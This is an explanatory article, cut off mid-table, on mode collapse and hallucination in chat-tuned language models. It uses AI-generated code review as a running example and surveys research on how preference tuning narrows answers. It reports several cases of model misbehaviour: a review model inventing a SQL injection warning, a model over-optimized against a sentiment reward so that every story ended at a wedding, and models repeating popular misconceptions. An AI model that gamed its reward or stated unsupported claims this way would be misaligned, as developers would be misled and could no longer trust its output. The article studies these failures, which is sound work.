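# Mode collapse and hallucination in chat-tuned language models, and their effects on code reviews and other structured output

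## What the two failures are, and what a generated code review contains

Mode collapse and hallucination are two failures of the language models behind chat assistants. In mode collapse, a model's answers concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones. In hallucination, a model states as fact something that the input or the world does not support. Both failures occur in code review, where programmers check a change before it goes into a shared program. Many software companies now have models write review comments. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such tool at Atlassian produces more than 40,000 comments a month.

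### The training behind a chat assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model is trained only to make this prediction, on a very large body of text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text.

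Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example instructions paired with good replies. Training still raises the probability of the next token in each example.

In preference tuning, people, or a scoring model that stands in for them, compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate scoring model to do this, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

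A chat-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and converse. Some have had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and many have also had preference tuning. Developers of open models often publish the base model alongside its chat-tuned version, so researchers can compare the two.

### One change to a Java program

A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the change and collects comments until someone accepts or rejects it. The main part of a pull request is the diff, the lines the change adds and removes. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues give a short example of a diff. It modifies a Java method named `handle`, which receives a web request, looks up a user and returns a page. The change makes the lookup asynchronous, so the program can keep working while it waits for the user's record.

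| Change | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| removed | `User u = userService.getUser(req.getUserId());` | looks up the user and waits |
| removed | `return ok(render(u));` | builds the page and returns it |
| added | `CompletableFuture<User> f = userService.getUserAsync(req.getUserId());` | starts the lookup and at once yields a "future", a placeholder for a result still to come |
| added | `return f.thenApply(u -> ok(render(u)))` | builds the page when the user's record arrives |
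| added | `.exceptionally(e -> internalServerError());` | returns an error page if the lookup fails |

A careful reviewer could raise at least two points. The last line receives the exception `e`, which describes what went wrong, and discards it without logging it. The diff's header also shows that `handle` returns a `Result`, but the new code returns a future. The compiler will reject that unless the developer has changed the declaration elsewhere.

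### Modes, and two kinds of variety

A model asked to review this diff sixteen times will usually give different answers, because software draws the tokens at random. The answers come from a probability distribution over everything the model could write. A mode is a peak in that distribution, an answer or cluster of answers with the same meaning that comes up far more often than its neighbours.

Suppose that all sixteen reviews make the same point, that the developer should log the exception, but each words it differently and none mentions the return type. One reads "log `e` before returning", and another reads "failures here will be invisible in production". The reviews then have the highest possible lexical diversity, or variety of wording, despite having the lowest possible semantic diversity, or variety of meaning.

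Entropy measures this. It groups answers by meaning and is defined as H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The effective number of different answers is 2^H. For the sixteen reviews above, H is 0 and the effective number is 1. If eight reviews raised the log and eight the return type, H would be 1 and the effective number 2. If thirteen raised the log and the other three each raised a different point, the effective number would again be about 2, even though the reviews raised four separate points.

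Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, write the same distinction as a formula. For a prompt *x*, a meaning *z* and a text *y*, and with the sum running over all meanings,

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z).

R is the distribution over what to express, and Q is the distribution over how to word it. Semantic mode collapse is a narrowing of R, which can happen without Q narrowing. To measure it, researchers asked models to write stories, had another model label each story by setting, genre and six other attributes, and computed the entropy of the labels.

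Real models come close to the invented example of sixteen reviews. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks from versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. By a related measure of effective number, the base model gave about 3.4 different answers and the fully tuned versions about 1.8. In story writing, one tuned version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so judging by wording alone would have suggested that tuning had made the stories more diverse.

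Measurements of diversity don't all agree, partly because researchers count different things. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025. Across answers to different prompts, instruction-tuned models had more lexical and less semantic diversity than their base models. Across repeated answers to one prompt, preference-tuned models had less of both. In programming tasks, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference tuning made code more uniform in wording and syntax, but produced a greater number of distinct working programs because more of the programs worked. The definition of mode collapse refers to *acceptable* answers because a model that merely stops giving wrong answers becomes less diverse without losing anything useful.

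### Content without support

Much of the vocabulary of hallucination comes from research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave trained annotators 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four by models of the time and one by a journalist. The annotators marked any text that the article did not support, and found some in more than 70% of summaries. Some of this text distorted what the article said. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, a "former London mayor". More often, the summary added information that was not in the article, and over 90% of those additions were wrong. The rest were true, such as the year of an election that the article had left undated.

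*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended the distinction to other kinds of generated text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, the output might date the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither confirm nor refute, and it may be true.

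Chat models often answer without a source document, which unsettled these definitions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the output with the model's training data as well as its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. The definition at the start of this section is broader and also counts false statements about the world.

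Hallucination is easier to check for in code review because the source is available. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues break a comment into its separate claims and call a claim grounded only if the diff fully supports it. They count the whole comment as a hallucination if any claim is ungrounded. This test is strict, since a true claim that depends on another file would fail it. Tools that read the whole codebase need a test that checks claims against more than the diff.

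Their example of a hallucination is a comment warning that the asynchronous lookup exposes the program to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's text runs as a database command. The diff contains no database query, but it also doesn't prove that `getUserAsync` handles its queries safely, so the claim is extrinsic in Ji and colleagues' terms. In another of their examples, the comment contradicts the diff by recommending a call to `isPresent()`, a method of Java's `Optional` type, on a value that the diff treats as an ordinary string. A developer can refute the `isPresent()` comment from the diff in seconds but has to open other files to refute the SQL comment.

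### The form of a generated review

Structured output is an answer in a fixed form that software can read, which a program needs if it has to attach review comments to particular lines of code. The form is often JSON, a notation made of named fields and their values. A schema defines the fields, their types, and which ones are required. Some systems enforce the schema by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema at each step of generation.

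A review comment typically has a location, a claim, a severity and perhaps a suggested fix. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) contains a working schema. Every finding must have a title of at most 80 characters, a body, a confidence between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 to 3, and a file path with a range of lines. Any suggested fix goes into the body. A script then posts each finding on its line of the pull request. With an invented file name and line number, the finding about the log could look like this:

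```json
{
  "title": "Failed user lookups leave no log entry",
  "body": "The handler receives e and drops it. Log e before returning the error page.",
  "confidence_score": 0.9,
  "priority": 2,
  "code_location": {
    "absolute_file_path": "/app/UserController.java",
    "line_range": { "start": 46, "end": 46 }
  }
}
```

The severity field can determine whether anyone sees a comment. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* posts only findings of priority 0 and 1, so the developer would never see this one. Anthropic's *Code Review* posts minor findings too, but marks them as "nits" to distinguish them from bugs that the developer should fix before merging.

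A schema constrains only the form of a review, so the SQL warning would fit it just as well, complete with line number and confidence score. A schema can also require an answer when the evidence doesn't provide one. OpenAI's requires an overall verdict of either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with no option for a diff too small to judge. A schema can avoid this by allowing an escape value, such as null or "unknown", for cases that the evidence does not settle. For example, Microsoft's *Code Review Full Output Format* allows null in the field for the code at fault.

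### Four comments on the user lookup

All four comments below would pass the schema.

"The `exceptionally` handler receives `e` and drops it, so this code records nothing when a lookup fails. Log `e` before returning the error page." This comment is grounded because the code under review supports every claim in it. The developer can check it by glancing at one line, and can probably fix the problem by adding one more.

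The comment "Consider adding more tests and make sure edge cases are handled" is generic because it would fit almost any code change. It is rarely false and takes a few seconds to read. The main harm probably comes later, when a developer who has read fifty such comments starts to skip the reviewer's comments, including the good ones. Generic comments also resemble mode collapse across inputs, where the model gives the same answer for every diff.

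An ambiguous comment is too vague or hedged for the reader to tell what it claims or how to check it. An example is "This could potentially cause problems with the result in some situations." This might refer to a real problem with the return type, or to nothing. The developer has to guess which result and which situations it means, and may end up redoing the whole review.

The comment about SQL injection is the invented one. It flags the direct use of `getUserId()` and recommends prepared statements, a standard way of keeping user text out of database commands. The old code passed the same value to the same service. To dismiss the warning, the developer must open that service, trace how it builds its queries and write a reply. A developer who trusts the warning may rewrite code that had no fault. Anthropic's documentation describes a false positive as "a round trip" for the author, which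 seems to understate the work when the claim is about security, because developers are reluctant to dismiss those.

### Agreement on facts, breadth in the search

A model can have either failure without the other. Its sixteen reviews might all make the same valid request for a log entry, or each invent a different vulnerability. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, one tuned model was right 93% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its sixteen answers amounted to about 1.3 different ones. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, a majority vote over sixteen answers did worse than a single answer because the models kept repeating the misconception. When the researchers suppressed a model's written reasoning on mathematics, accuracy fell and the final answers disagreed more often. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore weak evidence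 that they are true.

Whether variation is a fault depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks into four contexts by purpose. In the epistemic context, the purpose is factual correctness, so answers that differ in meaning are a fault, but differences in wording do no harm. In the interactional context, which includes brainstorming and fiction, the purpose is usefulness to the person asking, and most of the value comes from variety. In the societal context, the purpose is fair representation, and sameness is a fault because it erases groups of people. In the safety context, the purpose is robust behaviour, and sameness is desirable. One request can belong to several contexts. For example, a good answer to a question about managing severe chronic pain sticks to established medical facts and safe doses but still offers a range of treatments.

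A code review likewise mixes questions that have one right answer with questions that have many. Sixteen reviews should agree on whether the handler logs `e`, but they can reasonably differ on what to examine, such as error handling, the return type, timeouts, or the thread that now builds the page. Dhingra's scheme fits less well in one respect, because it puts hallucination at the varied end of the scale, while the TruthfulQA result is a falsehood at the uniform end. For reviews, it is safer to check each claim against the code and judge separately how wide a range of issues the claims cover together.

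Two standard measures do this. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. Suppose the missing log entry and the return type are the only real problems in the Java diff. Sixteen comments about the log have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Adding the false SQL warning lowers precision to 94% and leaves recall at 50%. OpenAI tests its own reviewer in a similar way. Its "coverage" test checks that the reviewer finds violations of a project's rules in a busy diff, and its "restraint" test checks that the reviewer doesn't flag clean changes.

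## 2022 to 2025: chat tuning is found to narrow what models say

The term mode collapse comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. A researcher writing as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied it to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post compared OpenAI's davinci, which served as the base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

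### Bugs, random numbers and wedding parties

janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. At 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Even at 1, the answers were nearly identical. They began by declaring that there is no one answer to the question and ended by leaving the matter to the individual. Many of the tokens had a probability above 99%. The answers from davinci varied much more. "Are AIs real?" drew almost the same stock reply from text-davinci-002.

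janus first guessed that the tuning examples had included diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and that the model had overlearned the pattern. Two other tests made this explanation look too narrow. In one, the model continued a story in the style of the message board 4chan, told by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired. In almost every continuation the narrator soon walked out, although OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few stories of that kind.

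The other test was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a tall peak at 97. Rewording the request could change the favourite, which was usually 97, 33 or 42 and received about 10% to 70% of the probability. When janus made the prompt look like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 spread its probabilities fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci. The tuned model therefore still had some ability to vary its answers, but seldom did so when the prompt looked like a question to an assistant.

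Raising the temperature setting did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense, and it followed the stock answer until the first nonsense word. Raising the setting should have restored the variety if tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature, as some readers suggested.

janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. After a small edit, the text went along with the new words for a while and then returned to nearly the same ending. janus then inserted a claim that people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence came out word for word as before. janus called such endings "attractors", a term from the study of dynamical systems for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. Some edits did break the pattern, and one produced the opinion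 that bugs are probably real.

The post also relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. His team had accidentally over-optimized a language model against a scoring model that rewarded positive sentiment, and every story the language model wrote ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

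### The correction and the replication

The post's original title blamed RLHF. Later in November 2022, janus added a correction saying that several credible sources had explained that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. The observations about text-davinci-002 still stood, but they were no longer evidence about RLHF.

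A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), explains that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on samples that humans had rated highly, rather than with RLHF. The follow-up added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and measured the entropy of each model's probabilities for the next number. On janus's two number prompts, one a plain question and the other a chat with an AI assistant, text-davinci-002 did collapse. On the plain question, text-davinci-003 did not have the same peak at 97. The follow-up also tried two new prompts, one imitating a Python session and the other a Unix command line. Across all four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

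The comparison first used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002. The authors acknowledged the flaw and added code-davinci-002 to the number tests. This weakened one of their findings, because davinci had sometimes been by far the most predictable model and code-davinci-002 never was. They had also rerun the lawyer story on davinci, and the narrator left in six of ten continuations. That result is weak evidence against janus, because davinci was the wrong model and the test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive. janus's own comparisons had also relied on davinci, though a footnote to the original post said that it was probably not the true base.

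One commenter objected to the measurement because the entropy of the next token can stay high even when every story ends at a wedding, since the events leading up to it can be worded in many ways. The commenter, who had found text-davinci-003's poetry much more monotonous than text-davinci-002's, proposed comparing whole answers by meaning. A coauthor of the post replied that they had tried this and given up because their tool had placed similar answers far apart.

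### Controlled measurements

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made that kind of comparison with models whose training they knew. They started from LLaMA, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version with SFT only, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They trained another with SFT followed by RLHF, using a scoring model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they generated sixteen summaries from each version.

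They scored each set of summaries in three ways. The first counted distinct words and phrases. The second was one minus the average similarity between the summaries' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The third used a model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and scored a set as more diverse if it had more contradictions and fewer implications.

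The RLHF version's repeated summaries of one post were much less diverse in wording and topic than the SFT version's. When the researchers compared single summaries of each of the 500 posts, the RLHF version was only slightly less diverse on these two measures, but even a slight drop suggests a style that persists whatever the input. The third measure, how much the summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference in either comparison.

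Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the scoring model alone could explain the drop in diversity across posts. For each post, they drew sixteen summaries from the SFT version and kept the one that the scoring model rated highest. By the first two measures, these summaries were about as diverse across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. The drop therefore depended on the RLHF training and not just on the scores.

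RLHF training normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and the Conjecture follow-up had suggested that this penalty protects variety. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied.

The result did not carry over to general instruction following, the task closest to ordinary chat, where initial experiments showed no meaningful difference between the SFT and RLHF versions. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures were at fault, because these suit short texts and the answers in this task were long, with the RLHF answers longer still. Another possible reason is that the SFT version may already have picked up a narrow range from its training answers, which were written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The study also compared the two tuned versions only with each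 other, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

For *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained their own models and measured the effect of each step in a typical tuning process. They measured the spread of next-token probabilities separately from the variety of finished answers, the two quantities in the dispute over the Conjecture follow-up. SFT and the reward-based step affected the two differently, so a researcher who looked at only one quantity could blame the wrong step. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the results, the reward-based step reduced variety the most in creative tasks.

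In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested random numbers again, this time with a known base model. They compared Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. Three came from the open training recipe Tulu 3: one with SFT only, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own chat version.

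The researchers asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The tuned versions gave 7 far too often, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more than any other number, but only by a little. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the tuned versions scored roughly ten or more times as high as the base model, and the SFT version was the closest to even among them. Larger models did worse than smaller ones.

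When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the counts of each number became more even. The full 70-billion-parameter Tulu version came closer to an even spread than the base model because it avoided repeats. A random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats. The base models' lists also most often had three, while the tuned versions' lists most often had none. A prompt that asks for several answers at once can therefore make a model look more random than it is.

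West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and always played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the larger models.

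| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, the SFT version was 45 points below the base model, and the DPO version was another 36 points below that. In rock paper scissors, most of the gap between the base and DPO versions appeared after SFT. So even within one family of models, which training step caused the largest drop depended on the task.

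Their last test used four-line poems on everyday subjects such as coffee and sleep. Readers compared pairs of poems from the base model, the full Tulu version and Meta's version. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four subjects, but never the one judged most pleasant. Readers' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and not with originality (−0.08). The experiment was small, with five poems per model on each subject, but it points to a possible cause. If people tend to prefer pleasant poems, training on their preferences will favour such poems.

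### The same metaphor from 25 models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests more typical of chatbot use than random numbers and games. They took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public set of real conversations with chatbots, had GPT-4o sort them, and kept 26,070 that allow many good answers. About 58% of these asked for creative writing and 15% for ideas. They chose 100 of these queries, which people checked, and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail.

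To measure how much a model repeats itself, the researchers computed the average similarity between the embeddings of its 50 answers to a query. In 79% of cases, the average was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is a weak baseline because answers to the same question share a topic and will be similar anyway. The researchers used temperature 1 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They called these settings maximally aggressive, which is an overstatement because the settings excluded the least likely tokens. They also tried min-p sampling, a method designed to increase variety, at temperature 2. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

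Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertising copy for a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that fell into two main clusters: time as a river and, less often, time as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight models on average, so the similarity was not just each model repeating itself. A team that asks a second company's model to review its code therefore has reason to doubt that the second opinion will be independent, although the queries were not about code review.

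The researchers then collected 25 human judgements on each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers, and compared them with automated judges' scores. The scores matched human judgements sharply less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a scoring model rates one of two equally good answers higher, preference tuning will push the chat model towards that answer.

### What was settled by the end of 2025

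By then there was good evidence, from several families of models and several measures, that tuning often narrows a model's answers to prompts with many good ones. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, had found this even in the colours that simulated people associated with words. In that study, preference-tuned models generally varied less than their base or SFT counterparts, and no model varied as much as real people. RLHF was not the only cause, since text-davinci-002 and the SFT version of Llama 3.1 had both narrowed without it.

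Researchers still disagreed about which training step reduced diversity most. Some studies attributed the loss to the reward step, while others attributed the loss in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. Work from 2026 suggests there is no general answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that two versions of Olmo 3 lost diversity at different steps of the same three-step process, depending on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and dataset.

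It was also unclear how much of the lost variety was useful. Kirk and colleagues, unlike Shypula and colleagues, had counted bad answers along with good ones. No one knew why models from competing companies gave such similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the models shared training data or were trained on text written by other models, but the companies had not published enough about their training for outsiders to check.

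## 2025: how preference tuning narrows answers, and remedies drawn from the theory

By 2025 there were many measurements of narrowing but no agreed explanation. Two papers that year each proposed one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributed narrowing to the taste of the people who rate answers, while *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributed it to the quantity that training maximises. Both start from a formula for the model that preference tuning would produce if it worked perfectly.

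### The model that perfect tuning would produce

Preference tuning tries to raise the reward, which is the score that a scoring model gives to an answer. It also penalises the model for moving far from where it started, because a model trained on reward alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, like the stories that all ended at a wedding. For a prompt x, training therefore maximises

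J(p) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ],

with both sums running over all possible answers y. Here p(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, p₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and r(x, y) is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The number β, always above zero, sets the weight of the penalty.

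The best p takes three steps to find. First, r equals β · log exp(r/β), so the two sums merge into one:

J(p) = −β · Σ p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / ( p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

Second, the products p₀ · exp(r/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), turns them into a distribution p\*:

p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Third, substituting p\* turns the objective into β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of p from p\*. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p\*. So the best possible tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). DPO has the same optimum.

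A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so the reward dominates only when β is small. Developers don't always keep β constant. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the divergence and used a controller to adjust β by up to 2% per update.

Training does not always reach the result the formula predicts. According to the formula, the stronger penalty that Kirk and colleagues tried should have moved their model back towards its more varied starting point, but its summaries became less varied.

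### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters favour text that feels familiar, whatever its merits. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them before, and judge easily read text to be truer and better. The paper calls this typicality bias, and takes an answer's probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is. The reward then has two main parts:

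r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p₀(y | x).

r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper adds a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for p\* produces an extra factor, exp(α · log p₀ / β), which is p₀ raised to the power α/β. The optimum becomes

p\*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β),

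where ∝ means "is proportional to". Any α above zero makes the power greater than 1, and that sharpens the distribution. When many answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and familiarity breaks the tie.

Suppose two comments on the Java diff are equally good, one about the missing log entry and one about the return type, and the base model writes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α is four times β, the power is 5. Since 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010, the first comment rises to 88% and the second falls to 12%. The effective number of different comments drops from 1.96 to 1.43.

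However, the power applies to the probability of each text, not each meaning. Suppose the point about the log has six wordings at 10% each, while the point about the return type has one wording at 40%. A power of 5 raises the return type's share from 40% to over 99%. A point that the base model can phrase in many ways may therefore end up less likely than a rarer point with one stock phrasing.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under the base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average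 in typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This second test is weaker because it didn't control for correctness, and because GPT-4 rated one of the four datasets, which is therefore little evidence of what people prefer. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers aren't necessarily equally good. A clear, well-organised answer might be both more typical and more helpful, and the estimated bias would then include a preference for helpfulness.

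It is harder to say how much narrowing this bias would cause, because the researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two comments of 100 tokens each, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 in the formula. With β at 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, and the 60% comment rises only to 61%. With β at 0.001, the power is 6.7, and the comment rises to 94%. The bias looks real, but whether it matters depends heavily on how weak the penalty is.

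When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tulu family of models for poems in the ordinary way, semantic diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. More than two thirds of the loss came before any preference tuning, so raters' taste in preference pairs cannot have caused that part, which may have come from the supervised examples instead.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

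The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* needs no training. A user who asks for one joke about coffee gets the most typical coffee joke. If the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread in the base model's training text. The paper's proof is limited because it assumes that the tuned model has a single fixed response to every prompt, and it shows only that a response with probabilities *can* match the base model's distribution.

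In the standard prompt, the user asks the model for five possible answers drawn at random, each with a numeric probability. A variant restricts the model to answers with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit makes the answers more varied. Because the method uses only the prompt, it works on closed models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, all of which the researchers tried.

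One test used a prompt for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". Under the ordinary prompt, three sample stories all opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting, with 30 answers per prompt under either method. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), 90 pairs per task:

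| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieves nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to add something.

The other tests were closer to practical work. On 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state", the method raised coverage (the share of right answers that came up at least once), and nearly every answer was still correct. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics problems by each method, then trained smaller models on the results. Before this training, these models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems from ordinary prompting lowered the average to 30.6%, while problems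 from a plain list raised it to 34.3% and those from standard verbalized sampling to 36.1%.

On the Tulu models, verbalized sampling kept poem diversity at about 30% after every stage of tuning. That is roughly two thirds of the base model's figure, so tuning had not erased the variety. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. In smaller models, the more demanding prompt sometimes lowered quality. The method also takes more time and tokens than asking for one answer, and quality falls if a prompt asks for too many answers at once.

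It is uncertain whether the probabilities account for the method's benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions, and judged it similar or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage when it was in the user's message, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. When the request was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, coverage was 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them. The placement of the request therefore mattered more than the probabilities. Adding probabilities did help a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, by 1 to 6 points. These questions have short factual answers, which may be better suited to a list than poems are.

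Other work also finds that prompting recovers only part of the diversity that tuning removed. Springer and colleagues asked tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for several different stories at once, or for ideas first and then a story. Diversity went up, but it did not reach the base model's level at any model size. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that, in longer searches, methods designed to vary a small set of answers start to repeat themselves long before a person looking for ideas has seen enough.

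Zhang and colleagues did not test code reviews, and their results on questions with 20 or more right answers may not carry over. The Java diff has perhaps two real problems. If a prompt demands five comments on it, nothing in the method keeps the model from filling the other three with problems that do not exist.

### A narrow target by design

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, needed no biased raters. They compared two answers, a and b, under the optimum p\*. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

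p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [ p₀(a) / p₀(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

If the starting model finds the two answers equally likely, only the exponential matters, and a small gap in reward becomes a huge gap in probability. For a gap of 0.1, the odds in favour of the better-scoring answer are:

| β | Odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |

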